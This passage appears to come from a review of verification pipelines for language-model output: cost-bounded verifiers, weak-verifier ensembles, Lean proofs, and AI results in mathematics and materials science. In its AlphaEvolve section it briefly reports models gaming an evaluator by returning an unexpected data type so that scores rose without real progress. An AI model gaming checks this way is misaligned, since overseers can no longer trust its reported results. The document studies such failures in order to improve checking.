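A verifier that scores easy questions well may be overconfident on hard ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, a preprint from October 2026, therefore extends SSV to a pool of cheap verifiers. The algorithm, Online Multi-Verifier Verification (OMVV), gives each verifier a weight and, for each answer, picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight.

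OMVV uses a logistic regression, fitted to past oracle verdicts, to combine the chosen verifier's score with the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree with this one. It compares the resulting score s with that verifier's own thresholds, which it updates as SSV does. When a random oracle call finds a wrong answer, SSV blocks the answer, but OMVV still accepts it and uses the verdict only for learning.

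The weights depend on a loss for each verifier k:

λ(s − g)² + (1 − λ)c_k

Here g is the oracle's verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong), c_k is the verifier's price, and λ balances accuracy against price. Suppose λ = 0.5 and two verifiers are priced at 0.10 and 0.20. If their average squared errors on easy questions are 0.25 and 0.18, their losses are 0.175 and 0.19, so the cheaper one is better. If their errors on hard questions are 0.35 and 0.20, their losses are 0.225 and 0.20, so the more expensive one is better. After each answer, OMVV multiplies every weight by exp(−η_H × estimated loss), where η_H is a learning rate. The squared error is available only for the chosen verifier, and only after an oracle call, so OMVV divides that term by the probability of observing it.

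The loss has no term for oracle calls, although they use most of the resources in the experiments. A verifier with a lower squared error will often need fewer calls, but the loss does not measure this directly.

OMVV's error rates obey a bound like SSV's, with a larger Δ because each verifier learns from only part of the stream. Its expected *regret*, the total loss beyond that of the best single verifier in hindsight, grows no faster than √T over T answers, so the average regret shrinks towards zero. With two verifiers, λ = 0.5, a smallest call probability of 0.1 and the best learning rate, the bound on average regret after 2,000 answers is 0.063 per answer. That is larger than the differences of 0.015 and 0.025 in the example above, so the theorem does not show that OMVV would have found the better verifier by then. The theorem also compares OMVV with one fixed verifier and does not guarantee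 that OMVV will switch when the questions change.

#### Measured gains over SSV

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers per question, and two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, served as cheap verifiers. The researchers assigned the verifiers costs of 0.10 and 0.20, compared with 1 for an oracle call. They ran SSV once with each verifier and set both error targets to 20%. The table shows the accuracy of the better SSV run and the cost of the cheaper one.

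| Dataset | Accuracy, SSV | Accuracy, OMVV | False acceptances, two SSV runs | False acceptances, OMVV | Cost per answer, SSV | Cost per answer, OMVV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 69.8% | 73.3% | 77%, 58% | 16% | 0.343 | 0.308 |
| Zebra Logic puzzles | 75.0% | 85.5% | 56%, 84% | 18% | 0.372 | 0.366 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 80.5% | 83.3% | 40%, 33% | 20% | 0.293 | 0.278 |
| DeepMind algebra | 93.8% | 96.7% | 48%, 26% | 14% | 0.272 | 0.263 |

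OMVV solved 2.8 to 10.5 points more questions and cost 2 to 10% less. SSV missed its false acceptance target in all eight runs. These misses don't contradict its theorem, because the MATH stream had at most 2,000 answers. Even if 1,000 of them had been wrong, the theorem would have allowed a false acceptance rate of 79% with a call probability of 0.05 and the step size in the table above. The small verifiers also gave wrong MATH answers an average score of 0.83 to 0.84, so SSV's thresholds had to move a long way.

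OMVV's gains probably come mostly from the recalibrated score and the agreement signal, which the SSV runs lacked, and owe little to choosing between verifiers. On MATH, OMVV called the oracle on 19.5% of answers, so the verifiers account for 0.113 of its total cost of 0.308. With verifier costs of 0.10 and 0.20, about 87% of answers must have gone to the smaller verifier. SSV used that same verifier and accepted 77% of wrong answers, compared with 16% for OMVV.

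A second test on MATH supports this reading. When easy and hard problems alternated one by one, too fast for the weights to adjust, OMVV still beat the better SSV run by 3.8 points. With blocks of 100 problems, it led by 2.5 points.

The paper also reports that on MATH, the probability of choosing the smaller verifier fell from 55% on easy problems to 19% on hard ones. These values do not fit the 87% figure. If they were right, OMVV's cost per answer would be at least 0.340, almost the same as the cheaper SSV run's. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. A fairer comparison would give SSV the same combined score, so that OMVV differs only in its choice of verifier.

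### Weaver: many weak verifiers and no oracle

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, try to make the cheap signal good enough to select answers on its own. Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 answers to each question, and 33 reward models and judge models assess them. Their method, Weaver, turns every assessment into a yes or no, estimates how reliable each verifier is, and selects the answer most likely to be right.

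Weaver estimates reliability from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose half of all answers are right, and verifiers A, B and C judge 90%, 80% and 60% of answers correctly, but nobody knows these values. If their errors are independent, A and B agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. For a verifier with accuracy a, let x = 2a − 1. Two verifiers agree at a rate of (1 + x₁x₂)/2, so the three agreement rates give

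x_A x_B = 0.48, x_A x_C = 0.16, x_B x_C = 0.12

So x_A² = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64. If A is better than chance, x_A is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. Weaver solves a larger problem of this type numerically, with separate accuracies for right and wrong answers.

Bayes' rule then combines the verdicts. If A approves an answer and B and C reject it, the odds that it is right are 9 × 0.25 × 0.67 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%, even though a majority vote would reject it.

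The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose B and C share some mistakes and so agree on 62% of answers instead of 56%. The same equations then put A's accuracy at 78% and B's at 92%, which reverses their order. Weaver drops verifiers that give the same verdict almost every time, which also reduces the dependence among the rest. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues find that extra verifiers help less and less, because they make similar mistakes on hard questions.

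#### Gains and the need for labels

The table shows the share of questions for which each method selected a correct answer. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and the two MMLU sets contain exam questions from many subjects.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
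| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed 79% of the average gap between majority voting and perfect selection. It did less well with a smaller generator, Llama 3.1 8B, and verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, selecting a correct answer for 70.0% of questions, although 97.4% had at least one among the 100 answers. Part of that gap may exist because a model that answers a multiple-choice question 100 times will often pick the right letter by chance.

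The group's summary, *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), states that the method works "without labeled data", but in the full paper the method needs some labels to estimate what share of answers is right and to set the cut-off between yes and no. The researchers also used training questions with known answers to exclude reward models that ranked answers no better than chance.

The paper gives conflicting figures, so it is unclear how many labels Weaver needed to reach 87.7%. In one comparison, Weaver averages 79.0% with a default cut-off of 0.5, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions, and 87.5% with labels for 5%. Another comparison gives 87.5% with labels for 1%, and a third gives 87.7% with the default cut-off. If the first comparison is right, Weaver needs labels for about 25 of 500 questions, and each label is an oracle call that the team makes in advance.

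Running all the verifiers takes 35 exaFLOPs (35 × 10¹⁸ calculations) per question, so this signal is cheap only compared with a very expensive oracle. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. They report that it kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut verification compute by 99.97%. They trained it on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so the result may not carry over to other subjects.

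### What unchecked acceptance saves and admits

All three methods break the rule that cheap signals only propose answers, Weaver most completely. On average, it gave a wrong answer to 12.3% of questions. For 8.1% of questions, none of the 100 candidate answers was right, and for the other 4.2%, Weaver failed to select a right one. Sending each selected answer to a perfect oracle would take about eight calls per error caught, ranging from about four on GPQA Diamond to twenty on MMLU College.

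SSV follows the rule for acceptances if a team fixes τ_A at 1. The next table estimates how much this would increase oracle use on MATH, assuming the normal curves above, a 5% target for each error and no random calls.

| | Level 2 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that are right | 92.2% | 47.9% |
| Share checked with two thresholds | 44% | 72% |
| Share checked under the propose-only rule | 91% | 86% |
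| False acceptances per 1,000 solutions with two thresholds | 4 | 26 |
| Extra calls per false acceptance prevented | 121 | 5 |

Accepting answers without an oracle check thus saves many calls and admits few errors on easy problems, but saves few calls and admits more errors on hard ones. A team could reasonably let the cheap score accept answers to easy problems and apply the propose-only rule to hard ones.

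SSV cannot make this distinction itself, because its decisions depend only on the score. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that SSV's guarantee holds only on average over all answers. Suppose a stream contains 900 wrong algebra answers and 100 wrong geometry answers. If SSV accepts 10% of the wrong algebra answers and 60% of the wrong geometry answers, it meets a 15% target for the overall false acceptance rate while accepting most of the geometry errors. OMVV's error guarantee has the same limitation.

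Setting separate thresholds for each subject would address this, but each pair of thresholds would be based on fewer verdicts. With ten equally common subjects, 10,000 wrong answers in total means 1,000 per subject. At a call probability of 0.05, Δ then rises from 0.15 for the whole stream to 0.59 for each subject.

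## Observation: pipelines in mathematics, science and research

The experiments so far used problems with known answers, so researchers could count every error. Open problems have no known answers, and the oracle's verdict is often the best information available. The useful questions about a pipeline for open problems are what proposes candidates, what decides on them, how many reach the oracle, how many pass, and what happens to the undecided ones.

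### AlphaEvolve: programs with a score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better algorithms and mathematical constructions. Language models propose changes to a program, and an evaluator runs and scores each new version. The higher-scoring programs become the starting points for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection.

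*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the evaluator scores every candidate, so there is only one tier. That is practical if an evaluation takes seconds. For evaluations that take hours, the original *AlphaEvolve* report (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a cascade. A program starts with easy tests and moves on to a harder one only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones.

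In an invented example, three tests take 1, 10 and 100 units of compute per program, 10% of programs pass the first, and 20% of those pass the second. The average per program is 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 4 units, compared with 100 for running the last test on every program. But if each of the first two tests wrongly rejects 10% of the programs that reach it and would pass the last test, the cascade loses 19% of the programs that would pass.

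A typical search needs thousands of proposals. Novikov and colleagues report that on a first set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, which anyone can confirm by expanding the formulas. The later study, of 67 problems, also found many matches and several improvements.

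Some candidates also went through a slower second check. Google used a simulator to evolve a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, then measured the winning rule in real use. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which confirmed the simulator's result.

The evaluator can certify a construction but not that it is the best possible. If a search ends without beating the record, it remains unknown whether the record can be beaten, however many programs the evaluator has scored.

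A score can also be wrong. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* lists "meaningless progress" among the problems users face, where the models sometimes find a program that raises the score by returning an unexpected data type. The usual remedy is for a person to notice the trick and repair the evaluator. The researchers also built an interface for monitoring runs.

### AlphaProof: proof or disproof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, which writes proofs in Lean. A neural network proposes proof steps, and Lean checks whether they are valid. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, and took up to three days for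 some of them. It did not solve the other two, which were combinatorics problems.

Inconclusive cases and bad translations do less harm in AlphaProof than in the Lean pipeline of *JURY-RL*. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can reach a definite verdict on a false statement. It also trains on the formal statements themselves, about 80 million of them, which a language model translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. A bad translation produces a different problem, but a proof of that problem is still correct and should be rewarded. *JURY-RL* rewards answers to the original problem, so a bad translation can lead it to reward a wrong answer.

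### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families and solutions of special cases for another 27%. About 156 families (42%) have a complete Lean proof.

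These numbers do not give a success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. A problem could be missing because the model failed or because the company thought the result too minor. Leech and colleagues contrast the 372 out of 4,000 with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the 45% may refer to a different set of problems.

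OpenAI published about 216 results that had no complete Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI labelled the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that unformalised results could contain errors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that corrections appear as new versions and that the old versions stay public. Outside mathematicians therefore had to decide which of the unformalised results to check.

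#### What checking found

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, some of them minor. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but they include only those in which somebody had found a problem within days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some to contain serious errors, according to Infobae.

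Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. If OpenAI is right, it caught the error a day after publication with a check it could have run beforehand.

The three withdrawals also show how one wrongly accepted result can undermine others that rely on it. Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the manuscript on this problem relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. If the manuscript's own argument and the two results each have a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the whole proof has only a 73% chance of being right. Reviewers should therefore first check the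 results that many others use.

Seven weeks later, some of the results had been checked much more thoroughly than others. One proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, by ruling out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a region where nobody had been able to before. Outsiders reran its Lean proof, and human experts had worked through the argument by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, was still unchecked in late November. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* article, quotes a number theorist who doubted that anyone yet understood it.

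#### What a Lean proof leaves open

When a proof is written in Lean, a human reviewer can check the statement instead of the proof. The manuscript on the zeta function has 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. A reviewer who trusts Lean has to read only those nine lines and the definitions behind them. As of 10 October, however, nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

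The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two proofs. In that case, Lean's check covers the result but not the written argument, which other mathematicians would read and reuse.

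A longer proof tested this division of labour in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and he published no conventional paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof-checkers by the next day. Using several checkers protects against a bug in one of them, but they would all accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team had reported checking the statement in the first days. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library later reviewed the proof and declared full confidence in it, according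 to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*.

Lean does not check whether a result is new, either. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that the list's maintainer did not know about. Checking novelty requires a separate oracle, in practice someone who knows the literature.

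According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the startup Axiom pairs computer-checked Lean proofs with versions that people can read, and peer-reviewed journals have accepted some of them. Journal review can catch a missing citation or an unclear argument, but it is slow, so it suits a few selected results better than several hundred at once.

### Materials: from calculation to laboratory

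GNoME, a 2023 Google DeepMind project, shows that a fast signal can save a lot of time, but that this helps little if people disagree about the oracle. Merchant and colleagues described it in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. They generated candidate crystals, many of them by swapping elements in known ones, and used a neural network to predict each candidate's energy. They then ran density functional theory (DFT), a much slower quantum-chemical calculation, on the promising ones to decide whether each was stable, meaning that it would not release energy by breaking up into other known compounds.

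The DFT results then served as training data for the next version of the network. Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from below 6% to above 80%. That cut the average number of calculations per confirmed structure from at least 17 to about 1.25. Most structures that the network rejected got no DFT calculation, so the 80% measures precision but not recall.

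The project found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known materials. When the researchers also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 remained stable. Merchant and colleagues also found 736 matches with materials that other researchers had made independently. These matches support the method, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of the 381,000 a laboratory could make.

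Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, reviewed the published structures and found little evidence of new, credible and useful compounds. They object more to the choice of oracle than to its accuracy. A standard DFT calculation assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, but a real sample forms at high temperature, and its atoms may mix at random among the available sites. So a crystal can pass the DFT test and still be impossible to make, or be an idealised version of a known material.

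#### When the laboratory check is also in dispute

A laboratory test seems to avoid this problem. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, mixed and heated powders to make compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) initially reported that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on how the atoms are arranged.

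*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the patterns and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, Leeman and colleagues thought the product was probably a known, disordered version of the predicted compound. If they are right, the software accepted many wrong candidates even though the samples were real. Like the translation check in *JURY-RL*, the automated reading of the patterns was a cheap signal that formed part of the oracle.

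Newer work often tests fewer candidates more closely. Zeni and colleagues (2025) used MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystals with requested properties, to design a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. They made the compound and measured 169 gigapascals. This measurement is more informative than a verdict of success because anyone can compare it with the target. But tantalum and chromium atoms were again partly disordered in the sample, and one compound cannot establish a success rate.

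In chemistry, the alternative to a laboratory test is often a model's evaluation. The developers of ChemCrow, an agent that plans chemical syntheses, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it acted as evaluator (cited in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026).

### Human experts as the oracle

Research that ends in an explanation or an argument may have no proof or measurement to settle it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for each paper, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results because the agents had made no substantial progress on the questions.

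Because the papers were unpublished, an agent was unlikely to find the answer online, and the authors knew the subject better than any other reviewer would. But they also knew their own solutions, which could have made them less open to a different approach. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail or how often such a judge rejects good work. The study does show that a pipeline can pass every intermediate technical check and still produce nothing the final oracle accepts.

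Kirgis and colleagues chose this kind of review partly because they consider blind peer review overstretched, inconsistent and often poor. Sending more machine-written papers to the same reviewers would make all three problems worse.

#### When proposals outrun reviewers

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the release took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If an expert needed 100 hours to check each of the 216 results without a complete Lean proof, checking them all would take 21,600 hours, or twelve working years, compared with about 650 hours to produce them. The 100 hours are an assumption, but even at ten hours each, checking would take more than three times as long as production. The work is also hard to share out, because only a few specialists can judge a given result.

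OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The Cambridge team's study of the mismatch between paper and code came four weeks after the announcement. Machine checking therefore took about a fifth as long as the search, and human checking, measured in calendar time, took several times longer than both together.

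Mathematicians dealt with the October manuscripts by choosing which to read. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his field, found seven relevant, and noted that only one had a Lean proof. He used relevance as his cheap signal, which is sensible for a reader with limited time. But it doesn't establish whether the other 23 manuscripts are correct, and errors in them may go unnoticed until somebody tries to use the results.

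Poor writing makes results harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Under Weitzman's rule, a result that would be worth 5 and is 50% likely to be right has a reservation price of 3 if the effort of checking it is valued at 1. If bad writing raises that effort to 3, the reservation price falls below zero and the result is no longer worth checking, so a developer can lose correct results by failing to explain them.

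The developer can also sort the queue. According to Infobae, Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Reviewers could then have started with the manuscripts where they only had to check the statement, the explanation and the novelty. A judge model could help order the rest, but there is strong evidence against letting it approve them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues cite a test in which language models judged research reports with less than 55% accuracy and did worst at verifying evidence.

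#### Holding back the undecided

OpenAI announced a later result without publishing the proof. In late October it said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the 1,147-page proof is correct before releasing it. This keeps a possible error out of the literature, but until the release only those five people can serve as the oracle and look for mistakes. OpenAI had already told the public, however, that the problem was solved.

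Epoch AI, a research organisation, separates the two stages more clearly in its collection of unsolved mathematical problems. A program checks each proposed solution. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch records the program's acceptance on the problem's page but adds the solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Readers can therefore tell provisional results from final ones. This works because Epoch chose problems whose solutions a program can check, and because solutions are still rare.

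#### Which checks to trust

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers. Formal verifiers are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. The bottom three tiers contain human judgement, weak signals and the opinions of models. The order is reasonable for the step each check performs, since Lean makes far fewer mistakes in checking a proof than a human referee.

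It is less useful for ranking whole pipelines. A person had to confirm the statement being proved in Lean, software had to identify the product of A-Lab's experiments, and a user had to notice when a program exploited a flaw in AlphaEvolve's evaluators. In each case a check from the upper tiers relied on one from a lower tier, and most of the known errors came from the lower one. A pipeline should therefore get the rank of the weakest step that its verdict depends on.

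### Missing comparisons and discarded candidates

The table lists what went into several of these pipelines and what came out.

| Pipeline | Input | Passed the check | Undecided or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, first set of problems | More than 50 problems | Improvements on about 20% | Whether better solutions exist |
| AlphaProof, 2024 Olympiad | 5 problems | 3 | 2 without a proof |
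| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems | About 156 results with complete Lean proofs | About 216 published without one |
| GNoME | Structures selected by the network | 381,000 stable in DFT | Whether most can be made |
| A-Lab | 58 target compounds | 41 claimed | Whether any were new |
| Agents on unpublished papers | 2 research questions | 0 | None |

The developers chose the problems in every row and reported their own results in all but the last, so the rows can't be read as success rates for two-tier verification. The pass rates may reflect how hard the problems were or how lenient the check was.

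Hardly any of these projects ran a second version with a different check. *CodeEvolve* (2025) comes closer than most. It compares an open system similar to AlphaEvolve with two other open systems under matched budgets, and the first system did better on six of nine problems. But this compares how the systems search, not how they check results. To measure the oracle's value, researchers would have to give the same proposals to a pipeline that accepts them on a cheap signal, then check both sets of accepted results. Observing existing pipelines can show that an oracle caught particular errors, but not how many errors a simpler design would have let through.

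Outsiders often cannot reconstruct what happened, either. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems were said to run the whole research cycle on their own. Seven of those only repeated runs mechanically, and one had no external evidence to support the claim. Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 that predates agents based on language models, had an externally validated oracle inside the loop. These counts are approximate because the survey covers mainly computational research and its raters agreed less often about autonomy than about code release.

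The pipelines' discarded attempts are their least visible part. After OpenAI's ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. In October it gave the total, roughly 4,000, but Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems too, according to Infobae. A list would let mathematicians see where the model fails and whether it avoids particular fields. To find correct work among the failures, they would also need the discarded attempts.

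Such an audit adds little work when the oracle is a calculation or a test. If a team sends 300 randomly chosen discarded candidates to the oracle and none pass, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the discarded candidates would have passed. For GNoME, that would mean 300 calculations on top of the vast number it already ran. If the oracle is a group of human experts, the same audit would take 300 reviews away from proposals already waiting for them.
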